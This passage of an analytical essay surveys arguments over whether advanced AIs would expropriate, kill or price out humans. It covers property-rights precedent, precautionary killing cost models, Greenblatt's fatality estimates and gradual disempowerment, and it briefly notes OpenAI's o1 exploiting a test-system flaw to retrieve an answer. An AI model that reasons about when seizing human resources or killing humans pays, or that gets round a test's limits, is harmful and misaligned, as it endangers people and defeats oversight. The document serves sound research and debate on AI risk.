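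Filan tested whether anyone reasons this way by noting that people kill pigs, though they could worry that this will teach future AIs to kill people. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about how AIs might treat them, while an AI will certainly know that stronger AIs are coming. He also said that animals kill one another, so sparing them wouldn't uphold a norm that they follow too. Filan's impression was that people who work on AI risk, who have thought a great deal about future AIs, are vegetarian more often than other people, though most still aren't. Their diets are weak evidence, since they may simply doubt that AIs will care what they ate. But an AI could also doubt that its successors will care how it treated humans.

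A second reply is that AIs may never become obsolete the way humans do. Engineers could design AIs to be easy to upgrade, and can inspect the AIs' workings and keep records of their training. Human brains evolved without these advantages, and Filan thought that even a digital copy of a brain might be harder to improve. If the A AIs can become B AIs whenever they need to, a rule against the useless will never apply to them.

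Like Barnett, Assadi raised the possibility that people could be upgraded too, but he didn't want to rely on it. A better reason to doubt that upgrading would remove an AI's fear is that an upgrade might change what the AI wants. This could happen because, in Assadi's view, values in both AIs and brains are mixed up with everything else instead of being stored separately. An AI that cares about making paperclips would not want to become a smarter AI that doesn't, and might prefer to stay obsolete and live on its investments.

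An AI might also escape the rule by building a newer model, handing over its property and shutting down, if it could be confident that the new model really had the same goals. The new owner would be productive, so the rule would not apply. Humans can leave money to their children, but under full automation the children would be just as unproductive. Assadi's reply to Filan is therefore weaker the easier it is for AIs to pass on their goals, because AIs that can do so easily need not fear that a rule used against obsolete humans will later be used against them.

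Filan also wondered what would happen once engineers had found every improvement that physics allows and the best AIs had nobody left to fear. Assadi thought this was a long way off. Even then, he said, fashions would change, and the AIs best at making one popular toy might not be best at making the next.

Even if some AIs were never at risk of being robbed themselves, other AIs could make it expensive for them to rob humans. Filan proposed an economy in which the most capable AIs do 60 per cent of the work, less capable AIs do 40 per cent and humans do none. Assadi argued that if the most capable AIs robbed humans, the less capable ones might strike or demand higher pay, because they could be robbed next. The most capable AIs would then have to weigh the value of the humans' property against higher labour costs.

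Filan answered that the top group could kill the weaker AIs too and run more copies of themselves on the captured computers. An army that conquers Alaska can't fill it with copies of its own soldiers, so conquest would tempt AIs more than it tempts people. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs might destroy their computers first, since computers are much easier to ruin than land. Small models may also be best for some simple, repetitive jobs, in which case the winners would have to replace the ones they killed. Neither man claimed to know how easily AIs could protect their computers. But on this version of the argument, humans would be safe because many weaker AI workers would fear for their own safety, and an economy run entirely by copies of one excellent model would have no such workers.

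### Whether a rule against humans would frighten AIs

Young people have reason to fear a law against the over-80s because they expect to reach 80, but no AI will ever become a human. AIs could therefore write a rule that takes property from humans for being human, whether or not they are useful, and its wording would never apply to any AI. Assadi himself considers a similar alternative, in which AIs have property rights because they are AIs.

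Laws have sometimes weakened one group's property rights without alarming everyone else. Under the old English doctrine of coverture, a husband took control of much of his wife's property, and men didn't conclude that their own was at risk. The line between husbands and wives was easy to see, and no man expected to cross it. Both would also be true of a line between humans and AIs.

Assadi thinks that AIs considering such a rule would recall Martin Niemöller's poem, which begins with the persecutors coming for someone else. Niemöller was a Lutheran pastor who initially supported Hitler and had no objection to discrimination against Jews. He became a dissident when the regime turned on Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, some of whom belonged to his own congregation. Assadi draws the lesson that people should protect others' rights to protect their own. The story does show that persecution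 can spread further than bystanders expect, but Niemöller felt no alarm until it had. If AIs are like the early Niemöller, they will see no danger in the precedent while there is still time to save humans.

If AIs limited the law's protection to themselves, other AIs might ask why humans were excluded. The likely answer is that humans were rich, weak and no longer useful, which would worry an older AI that expected to become all three, whatever the rule was called. AIs that had written "AIs only" into law would have shown that they were willing to draw such lines, and could later write "AIs trained after 2060 only". Assadi also doubts that the natural division is between humans and AIs. If different AIs worked for many years in companies and countries that included people, they might form mixed alliances instead.

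Mixed ownership would help too. Assadi notes that AIs could dislike an expropriation without fearing for themselves, if it threatens someone they employ or trade with. For example, an AI that had lent money to a human landlord would object if others seized the building and cancelled the mortgage. But those taking human property could avoid giving such creditors a reason to object. A company's share register lists its owners, so a law could transfer every human's shares to AIs and leave the AIs' own shares, loans and contracts unchanged.

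A rule against humans would probably raise Δp by less than a rule against the useless. An obsolete AI would fall under the second rule as written, but to judge its risk under the first, it has to predict how other AIs will extend the rule. A rule against humans could still deter AIs if humans owned very little, since at h = 1 per cent an extra risk of about one percentage point is enough. An AI that saw its peers dispossess several billion people, and was less than 99 per cent sure that they would stop there, would have enough reason to refuse to join them. At h = 20 per cent, it could gain by joining in even if it were only fairly confident that they would stop.

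### Taking only part of what humans own

The argument so far assumes that the AIs take all human property or none, but they could take part of it. Suppose they seize a fraction *f*, such as a tenth, and other owners conclude only that they too might lose a fraction *f* one day. The gain is *fh* and the expected loss is *f* × Δp. The fraction cancels, so in principle an increase in risk that deters a large seizure also deters a small one.

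A small seizure may frighten people much less. Governments already take part of people's income and property in taxes, and owners keep investing as long as they can roughly predict how much. AIs that took 10 per cent of humans' property could present it as one more tax, and could then do it again. Ten such levies would leave humans with 35 per cent of their original property, and thirty would leave them with about 4 per cent, unless their property grew in between.

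Assadi accepts that a stronger party can sometimes gain by taking part of a weaker party's property. He mostly objects to the claim that it would gain by taking everything. When Filan asked whether he expected a war in which humans lost a tenth of what they owned, he said that such a war would be much more likely if AIs had no property. If AIs did have property, he said, humans would have no reason to fight them, though he agreed that AIs might still fight humans. Humans who denied AIs rights or attacked them anyway might end up with less than they were supposed to get, but still with something. He expects wars and revolutions to continue in a world of many AIs, and he expects some owners to lose their property in them. So even if he is right, the precedent would protect humans more reliably from losing everything than from losing a lot.

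Filan was also concerned that a first breach could set off others. If each of 200 AIs had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of robbing humans, even without a good reason to, the chance that at least one would do it would be 63 per cent. Other AIs would then trust the rules less, so the next robber would do less further damage to its own security. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning, but suggested that AIs might police one another because a breach by any of them would undermine the whole system. They would then need to punish even small thefts from humans, before the thefts became normal.

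### Why AIs would need property of their own

An AI that owns nothing loses nothing when the precedent makes property less secure, however large Δp is. It would also get nothing if the robbers divided the loot in proportion to wealth, so it would press for some other division, and any share would leave it better off. This is why Assadi wants the law to let AIs earn wages, refuse work, make contracts and own land, shares and bonds. Salib and Goldstein also propose rights for AIs, but they assume that AIs would want to buy human labour. Assadi's argument doesn't need that assumption, and he intends it to cover people who live entirely on income from property.

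Assadi illustrates the argument with a paperclip maximiser, a standard imaginary AI that cares only about the number of paperclips. Its first choice might be to take over the world and turn it into paperclips, but a revolution could fail. If it can work, invest and spend its income on paperclips, it has a safer way to get many of them. An AI with no legal standing lacks that option. Assadi adds that denying rights to all AIs would give them a shared grievance, which would make humans against AIs a more obvious dividing line in a conflict.

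He would give these rights only to AIs whose goals stay fairly consistent from one situation to another, not to the models available when he spoke. Humans could own data centres, the companies that build AIs, and anything else except the AIs themselves. This arrangement is comfortable for humans, but the more they own, the larger *h* becomes and the more fear it takes to protect them.

Filan asked why any company would pay to build an AI that could keep its own wages. Assadi first answered that companies would train AIs to hand the money over willingly, which would give them a commercial reason to get the AIs' goals right. Filan replied that a company that could do that could train an AI to do whatever the company wanted, and humans would hardly need the protection of property law. Assadi responded that the first AIs may well be easy to align, but that goals could drift as later generations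 replace them, and property rights would matter most after that drift. He also suggested a compromise in which the developer keeps a stake in the AI's earnings, like a tax.

AIs would have more reason to keep human law if they came under it while they still needed people. Assadi expects AIs to overtake people at some tasks long before others, so that for many years they will need human customers, courts and partners. During that time they would build up savings under human law, and they would still be living under it when human work became worthless. AIs that developed outside that law would have no savings that depended on it.

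None of this restrains an AI that can do without everyone else. Assadi says that if one AI could kill all humans by itself and rebuild what it needed in days, it would have no instrumental reason not to steal everything, because it would need nobody's trust. A commenter on Hanson's post similarly argues that shared law works only if it also stops anyone from gaining overwhelming power. Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at about 5 to 10 per cent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He thinks much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI, or a well-coordinated society of AIs, that rapidly outgrows the rest of the world economy.

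## The case that AIs would kill harmless humans for resources or as a precaution

An AI that didn't depend on anyone else would lose nothing by breaking the rules, but it would still need a reason to kill people who leave it alone. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, describes two possible reasons. The AI could use the energy and matter that humans live on for its own ends, and humans might build a rival AI.

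Soares is writing about an AI that is completely indifferent to humans and all other sentient life. He expects AIs to be like that, but he doesn't argue for it in the post. Someone who thinks AIs will be at least slightly fond of people could agree with every step of his argument and still expect to survive.

### Uses for what humans live on

An AI could burn plants, animals and people for energy to get its work done sooner. Soares recalls, from a calculation he has not rechecked, that burning everything alive on a square metre of the Earth yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If that held across the planet, burning all life on Earth would yield about ten days' worth of sunlight, which might let an AI launch its space probes slightly earlier. Probes that leave earlier can reach some galaxies that would otherwise have moved out of range as the universe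 expands.

Space contains far more energy than Earth does, but Soares argues that an AI that could mine asteroids would still have reason to take Earth's forests, as long as they yield more energy than it takes to collect them. An AI might also build a Dyson sphere, a vast set of collectors that surrounds a star and captures all its light. If it built one around the Sun, Earth would freeze, even if the AI had no interest in anything on it.

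Soares argues that even people who own nothing have bodies and surroundings that an AI could use, so the AI would always gain some resources by killing them, though perhaps few.

Barnett hoped that AIs would spare humans because humans, unlike animals, can make agreements. Soares thinks a capable AI would stop trading with a person once it could rearrange her atoms into a better trading partner. People still keep cows because they can't yet turn a cow's parts into anything more useful, and he expects cow numbers to collapse if laboratories learn to grow meat. Horses have already lost most of their work to cars, and the remaining ones are alive because some people like horses.

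### The threat of a second AI

Barnett expects AIs to gain less from removing humans as a threat as humans lose influence. Soares argues that some gain would remain, because people who have just built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, may be able to build another. Even if those people were helpless against the first AI, the second might be able to challenge it. Barnett's hunter-gatherers can't create a new great power to challenge existing governments, but engineers with enough computers might be able to create a rival to the first AI, even without votes, soldiers or jobs.

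An AI could guard against this by watching everyone, but Soares thinks clever people would keep trying to evade the surveillance, so killing them would be simpler. The researcher Carl Shulman disagreed in the comments, arguing that several superintelligent police officers for every human would use little energy compared with human bodies. The officers could also run the places where humans lived, and an AI society would need the same security technology anyway. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious trouble from humans much lower than one in a billion.

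Their disagreement comes down to a comparison of costs. Let *g* be the share of its resources that an AI spends on guarding humans, *r* the share it still expects to lose to a human-built rival, and *k* the share it would lose by killing everyone, including any precedent cost. Killing humans purely as a precaution pays only if

g + r > k.

On Christiano's figures, an AI would expect to lose less than roughly a billionth of its wealth by sparing humans, so a loss of a billionth from the precedent set by killing them would be enough to protect them. A weaker AI might still face a one per cent chance of losing everything to humans, however well it guarded them. It would then have reason to kill them unless it expected to lose more than a hundredth of its wealth by doing so.

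An AI could also stop people from building a rival without killing them. Building a powerful AI takes many computers, which the first AI could confiscate. And if the world already contained many strong AIs, a new one would have to catch up with all of them before it could threaten any. Soares's precautionary argument therefore applies best when a single AI has just seized power from people who still run data centres, and much less when people lost their relevance decades ago and own little computing power. It would still apply to the rentiers who own the computers in Restrepo's model, because nobody would need their work but they would own what it takes to build a rival.

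### Deaths that nobody intends

Soares doesn't think most of the killing would have to be deliberate. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about humans, "we tend to die as a side effect". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, compares this to how people destroy orangutans' forests, though most people bear orangutans no ill will.

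Christiano finds death from the by-products of industry much more plausible than death from a Dyson sphere. One such by-product is heat, which almost all the energy a civilisation uses eventually becomes. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that a planet like Earth could become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if its energy use grew by around 1 per cent a year. Over 1,000 years, that growth would multiply energy use about 21,000-fold. AIs that doubled their energy use every year would reach the same multiple in under 15 years. Self-preservation might not make them stop in time, because many machines can work at temperatures that would kill people.

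*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which robots gain legal rights, do almost all the work and come to outnumber humans as consumers and voters. In one region after another, farmland earns more under solar panels than under crops, and pollution that poisons only people doesn't matter to the machines. Humans protest, but they have no economic or political power, and most of them starve. Critch and Tsimerman classify this as unintentional because nobody set out to kill humanity, although the machines do kill some violent protesters as pests. Much of the harm comes from land prices and could happen without any AI seizing power.

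Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live in many places and conditions, so some might adapt to a disaster that kills most others. Anyone who predicts extinction, and not just great harm, has to explain why these survivors would die too. Overheating explains this better than starvation does, because survivors would have nowhere to go if the whole planet were too hot to live on.

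### What it would cost to spare humans

Very little of the Sun's light reaches Earth. From the Sun, Earth looks like a disc of area πR², where R is Earth's radius. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d to Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². With R = 6.4 × 10^6 metres and d = 1.5 × 10^11 metres, Earth's share is

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10,

or about 4.5 ten-billionths. An AI that enclosed the Sun but left a gap for Earth would give up that fraction of its energy. Human bodies need far less. Yudkowsky puts their consumption at 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, which is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that Earth receives. Growing food for them would take more, since crops capture only a small part of the light.

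Keeping humans alive would probably hinder an AI mainly by delaying it. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers an AI that expands its industry as fast as it can. To keep people alive, it would have to move them into shelters before the environment became deadly. Greenblatt thinks this would delay the AI by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. Because galaxies move out of reach over billions of years, the AI would lose something like a billionth of everything it could ever use if it were delayed by a year.

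Preserving Earth would take more resources than building shelters, because the AI would have to do more of its early growth in space. Greenblatt estimates that it would still probably take less than a billionth of the AI's long-run resources. Scanning people's brains and running them as software, known as *uploads*, would take the fewest resources and might need only a trillionth, but many people would regard that as death.

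Christiano similarly guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. He says a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Humanity already spends more than that on things that matter very little to people, such as respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He argues that if killing humans would gain an AI so little, even a very slight preference for them to live or die would matter more to it than the resources.

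An AI at war with other AIs would give up more by sparing humans. A few days' delay to spare them would hardly reduce the total that AIs could ever obtain, but one AI could lose its share if a rival claimed it first. Christiano thought this was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

### Why a tiny cost might still be too high

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky replies to people who think AIs will leave Earth alone because the solar system is large. He compares the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth to $77 of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. Arnault could afford to send you $77, but he won't, because he gains nothing from it. An AI that left a gap in its Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach Earth would have slightly less energy for everything else it wanted.

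Commenters on the essay objected to the choice of Arnault. He has given about $100 million to charity, so it would have been correct to guess that such a rich man would spare a little for others. Humans would also be asking to keep something they already had, which most people grant more readily than a gift. One commenter suggested asking instead whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if other billionaires would find out. Similarly, an AI that had killed its makers might seem untrustworthy to any alien superintelligence it later met. That risk would remain even if nobody on Earth were left to object, though the aliens might care no more about humans than about rocks.

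Yudkowsky said he meant the analogy only to show that great wealth doesn't give anyone a motive to be generous, and he is right about that. In a question session for the podcast Bankless, he also agreed that an AI would need to care about humans only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare them. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even that much is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

### Whether caring a little is enough

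Commenters on Greenblatt's notes dispute what "caring a little" means. One critic values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, so he spends his whole fruit budget on peaches rather than setting aside 1 per cent for apples. Likewise, an AI might slightly prefer a universe with humans in it, but much more strongly prefer having one more galaxy.

Suppose that sparing Earth costs one galaxy and that the AI can reach a billion. If it cares about humans in the way Greenblatt has in mind, it sets aside some fraction ε of its resources for them, whatever the total, and they survive if

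ε × 1,000,000,000 ≥ 1.

The critic's AI instead values humanity at *v* galaxies and spares it only if *v* ≥ 1. Unlike the first AI, it doesn't become more likely to spare humans as it gets richer. If it valued humanity at a thousandth of a galaxy, or as much as 100 million stars, it would still kill humans.

Another commenter thought that an advanced AI was very unlikely to care in Greenblatt's way, because ignoring how much it could do with a fixed fraction of resources would make it worse at many other things. Greenblatt replied that an AI might not judge everything by the final arrangement of matter. Most people wouldn't kill a planet full of aliens for useful materials, even if they had no particular love for the aliens. They would respect the aliens' wish to go on living because they would give up so little by doing so. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post, makes a similar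 comparison with a civilisation of intelligent octopuses and suggests that AIs could pick up this attitude from the human writing that developers train them on.

Greenblatt's reply is persuasive about how an AI could come to spare humans, but much less persuasive about how likely that is. Humans are his only example of a species that respects others in this way, and they do so selectively, with orangutans among the species they have harmed. Some of his critics thought that very few of the motives an AI could end up with would include this kind of respect. If there were good reason to expect it, they said, people would already have solved most of the alignment problem.

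An AI might also care about humans in a way that didn't help them. Soares thinks an AI that was fond of something like humans could replace them with an improved imitation, just as people trying to preserve nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. He wouldn't count that replacement as human survival. Another commenter imagined an AI that wanted only a particular computation found in human brains. It might fill the world with chips that performed that computation and have no use for the rest of a person.

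### Greenblatt's estimates

In September 2025, Greenblatt guessed that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of all living people on average and have about a 25 per cent chance of causing human extinction. He described his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

Industrial expansion accounts for the largest share of the extinction risk in his estimate. He gives an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive. If they do, he gives a 20 per cent chance that the motive isn't enough, for instance because the AIs are impatient, are racing one another or never get round to acting on it. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70 per cent chance that the AIs have such a motive and that it is enough. He raises this a little because some AIs might care a lot about humans and others might not want to expand quickly. That leaves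 a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

AIs might also want to kill people, or to change them so drastically that it amounted to killing them, perhaps because humans were so prominent in their training. Greenblatt gives this an 8 per cent chance of causing many deaths and a 4 per cent chance of causing extinction. The takeover itself could be deadly too. If expansion doesn't wipe humans out, he expects the takeover to kill a quarter of them on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction. Together, the three causes give an extinction risk of about 25 per cent. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the average share of people killed is

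0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

This estimate depends heavily on the 85 per cent figure, which Greenblatt says he ran out of time to defend in detail. He later gave only a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough about humans, for their own sake, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on them. He relied more on the idea that someone else would give the AIs something in return for keeping humans alive. This might be aliens whom the AIs met in space, or a distant civilisation that they could never contact. In the second case, each side would do what the other wanted because it predicted that the other would do the same, which philosophers call *acausal trade*. Greenblatt thought there was about a 75 per cent chance that trade would give AIs enough reason to keep humans alive, provided they cared about such deals and nobody offered them more for something else.

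Soares accepts that an AI might store scans of human brains and sell them to aliens, but he has never been convinced by the theory of deals between parties that cannot contact each other. A commenter added that some buyers might want humans kept in a zoo or as frozen copies. In later comments, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something similarly bad to them, to about 35 per cent.

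None of these figures covers humans who lose their relevance lawfully. Greenblatt's definition of takeover excludes power that AIs obtain by paying or trading with humans, as long as they largely keep their side of the deals. If AIs became dominant that way, no one would die in a takeover, and humans might still own the land, so AIs would have to buy it or break the law before building on it. But a lawful economy could contain many competing AIs, and competition is one of the conditions under which Greenblatt thinks AIs' slight caring about humans would fail to protect them. His figures are therefore little help in judging whether humans would be safer or less safe if AIs gained power lawfully.

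### Whether AIs would want ever more resources

Soares assumes that an AI always has a use for more energy and matter. Carlsmith's hypothesis that capable AIs would seek power by default rests on a similar assumption, which philosophers have recently challenged. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help with many goals, but doubts that many AIs would therefore seek so much of it that humanity would permanently lose control of its future. He gives the example that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

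An AI without such scruples would be the indifferent AI that Soares describes. Thorstad asks why anyone should expect developers to build one. Almost any AI will be misaligned to some degree; it might, for example, slightly overvalue people drinking green tea. To be dangerous in the way Soares fears, it would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or want something else so much that this outweighed its concern for them. Thorstad thinks the known failures of training are much less serious than this. In one, an AI trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. He also asked OpenAI's chatbot GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

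A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a far more capable AI would do if it had the chance. Yudkowsky's essay also describes something an AI did. OpenAI was testing whether its o1 model could break into a piece of software, but the software had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system and used it to start the software and retrieve the answer. Yudkowsky concludes that training AIs on difficult problems makes them persistent. But o1 was persisting at a task that OpenAI had given it, which is very different from wanting all the sunlight for itself.

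Yudkowsky's argument about commercial pressure is better. He argues that if an AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. An AI that didn't like hard work might also build a hard-working one to serve it. Even one AI that wanted all the sunlight could put Earth at risk, unless the others stopped it. This makes it unlikely that every AI will be content with few resources, but it doesn't show that the ambitious ones will be indifferent to humans, since people will also pay for AIs that treat them well.

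The philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim that AIs would seek power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he imagines choosing an AI's goals at random and asks which options would usually serve them best. Suppose you don't know whether a guest likes tea, coffee or cocoa best. A kitchen with all three is never worse for her than a kitchen with two, and a third of the time it is better because the smaller kitchen lacks her favourite. But you couldn't predict whether she would prefer a kitchen with tea and coffee or one with coffee and cocoa. Similarly, Tarsney proves that an AI's options often can't be ranked by power unless you know its goals. He thinks power is a better guide to what AIs will do if they have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

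Even a reliable incentive might be too weak to matter. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that humans' ability to override an AI hinders it whatever its goals are, but concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict behaviour. The incentive would also disappear once humans could no longer override anything.

An AI that already had nearly all the power would gain some energy and matter by killing harmless humans, but it would permanently rule out any future in which those people were alive. It might later want to study them or trade them to someone who valued them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared sparing humans for this reason to paying a dollar a year to store an inherited work of art in case a buyer turned up. If sparing humans takes a billionth of an AI's resources, even a small chance of a buyer could justify it. But if the buyer would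 be satisfied with brain scans, the AI could keep the scans and still use the planet.

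## The case that humans could be priced out or outvoted without violence

A law-abiding AI that wanted a field for its solar panels would have to buy it, but the law would not stop it from offering more than any farmer could pay. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose their influence, and eventually even food and shelter, through many ordinary decisions of this kind, without any AI plotting against them.

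Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that governments and markets treat people reasonably well partly because they can't run without them. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but also simply by being needed. A government that needs taxpayers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs soldiers can't mistreat their families too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on people may matter more than voting, and that it is overlooked because no society has ever existed without it.

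### From lost wages to unaffordable food

The process would begin with competition between firms. An AI doesn't need years of schooling, works without rest, and can run in as many copies as its owner's computers allow. Companies that employ people must also follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social security, while few similar rules apply to AIs. A company that insists on human approval for every decision would fall behind one that doesn't. Once people expect machines to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which makes the machines more necessary.

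Workers might not be able to tell from their wages that they are about to be priced out. In a simplified model in Kulveit and colleagues' paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

People without wages also matter less as customers. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the US economy, so firms mostly make what households want. If AIs and AI-run firms did most of the buying, other firms would serve them instead. People might still live comfortably on shares or state payments while controlling less and less of a growing economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to get basic goods even though the economy is richer than ever. AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and firms switch to more profitable work and stop maintaining the supply chains that keep humans alive. Some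 goods could stay cheap, so a person who couldn't afford enough food might still have endless virtual entertainment.

### A worked example of pricing out

Suppose a man lives on a state payment of $50,000 a year and spends $10,000 of it on land and energy, through his rent, his heating and part of his food bill. The payment grows by 5 per cent a year, while the price of land and energy grows by 10 per cent. After 30 years, the payment is 4.3 times as large and the price 17.4 times as high. Compared with today, his income buys

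(1.05 / 1.10)^30 ≈ 0.25

times as much land and energy, or about a quarter.

By most measures he has done well. He receives $216,000 a year, and many manufactured goods may have become cheaper. But the land and energy he used to buy for $10,000 now cost about $174,000, and after 35 years they would cost more than his income. Long before then, he would have to move to a smaller, colder home.

Owning land could reverse this. If he owned his home and the solar panels on its roof, he wouldn't have to buy housing or electricity after they had become expensive. If he also owned a second plot and rented it out, his rental income would rise with the price of land.

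A share of the whole economy could protect him too. If the economy grew by 10 per cent a year and he kept a fixed fraction of it, his income would buy as much land and energy as before. If the economy grew by 12 per cent and the price of land and energy still grew by 10 per cent, his income after 30 years would buy

(1.12 / 1.10)^30 ≈ 1.7

times as much.

To keep a fixed fraction, though, he has to reinvest enough for his wealth to grow as fast as the economy. If his shares return 13 per cent a year in an economy growing by 10 per cent, he can spend 3 per cent of his wealth each year. If he needs to spend 5 per cent, his wealth grows by only 8 per cent, and after 30 years his fraction of the economy has shrunk by about 42 per cent. This is hardest for people with small savings, whose living costs take up more of their return. They may also earn lower returns. Trammell, in *Capital in the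 22nd Century*, cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that people who enter the age of AGI with very little would be unable to support themselves if they lost their jobs.

The example also shows how relative disempowerment can become absolute. If factories can make as much of something as people want, buyers need only enough money to cover the cost of making it, but when the supply is fixed, as with land, they have to compete with what everyone else can pay. If humans received 1 per cent of the world's income and spent the same proportion of it on land as AIs did, they would get about 1 per cent of the land. For ten billion people, that is roughly 150 square metres each, while farms today use about 2,000 square metres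 of cropland per person. Economic growth alone therefore doesn't guarantee that farmland would stay affordable. Humans could spend a larger share of their income on land, and might learn to grow food in less space. AIs might also prefer deserts or outer space, which would keep farmland affordable.

### Whether owning capital is enough

If humans owned most of the economy when AGI arrived, they might go on owning it. The Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument for this. With equally good AI investment advisers, everyone would earn the same return, so each person's share of the total would stay the same. Christiano observes in *Machine intelligence and capital* that who was rich a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on today's world. But he thinks there is a good chance that the division of resources soon after human-level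 AI arrives will last.

Beren Millidge (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that owning capital will not keep humans in power. He compares humans to the landed aristocrats who owned most of Europe's capital before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats also controlled politics, and the new industries needed enormous investments, so they should have kept their position. Yet within one or two centuries they had become minor players, in many countries without violence.

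Millidge thinks landowners lost ground partly because wealth took a new form. They knew how much a field could yield but not how much a factory on it could earn, so they couldn't charge the industrialist a rent that captured all of his profit. Buying a little of everything would not have been easy either. Even today's index funds mostly hold companies that are already large, while in a period of rapid change most growth comes from new ones. Some new companies grow by reinvesting their own profits and hardly need outside investors.

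Millidge also argues that humans would eventually lose most of their share of wealth even if independent AIs captured only a little of it in each round of growth. If AIs captured 1 per cent of the wealth that would otherwise have stayed with humans in each round, humans would own 37 per cent of the total after 100 rounds. He suspects that existing owners today keep less than half of new value. If humans kept only half of their share in each round, they would own about 3 per cent after five.

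This calculation assumes that wealth moves only from humans to AIs. If humans lost 1 per cent of their share in each round but regained 0.25 per cent of the AIs' share through taxes or good investments, the human share would fall towards 20 per cent and level off there, where losses equal gains.

Wealth would pass from humans to AIs only if some AIs could keep what they earn. In the comments on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, a critic argued that humans would have no trouble keeping up if their AIs were completely loyal and as capable as any others. The critic compared this to an industrial revolution in which aristocrats with 60 per cent of the capital also had 60 per cent of the industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. Competition among AI workers might also leave them nothing to save once they had paid for the computers they ran on, though companies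 face the same pressure and some still become very large.

Even if AIs are loyal, wealth might not stay in human hands. Kulveit's *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* criticizes economists' tendency to assume that society will keep its present structure after AGI. The discussion that followed included the example of a philanthropist who sets up a foundation, run by AIs, that advances science, keeps its patents and reinvests the income. The AIs do exactly what the founder asked, but no human receives the money, and he may be unable to get it back if he changes his mind.

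Owners may also have little control over what their companies do, because managers know far more than shareholders. Millidge expects this gap to widen when AIs are the managers. He still thinks human living standards would probably rise for decades or longer, just as many descendants of aristocrats now live better than their ancestors did. In the long run, he thinks human survival depends on how fiercely AIs compete with one another and how much they want the resources that humans need. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses the comparison with aristocrats more optimistically, to illustrate a peaceful transition in which humans and AIs share power and both benefit.

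All of this assumes that AIs honour human property. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, doubts that they would, and expects AIs to end up controlling all the capital if the law lets them own any. He quotes Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human legal titles to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Assadi's argument from precedent is one answer, but it works best when humans own such a small share of the total that AIs would gain too little from stealing it. Humans would then also be least able to outbid AIs for land, so they could still be priced out.

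### State payments and votes

Governments could tax AIs and pay the money to people. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make people depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They compare it to countries funded by oil, where governments need little tax from citizens and can more easily ignore what citizens want.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison with oil states to argue that governments should start taxing AI now, before they lose the incentive to look after people. It claims that most citizens of oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have high average incomes and publicly funded schools and hospitals. Oil wealth can make rulers less answerable to citizens without leading them to let citizens starve. Still, every oil state so far has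 needed human soldiers, police and officials, and a government that had automated those jobs would have less to fear from hungry people.

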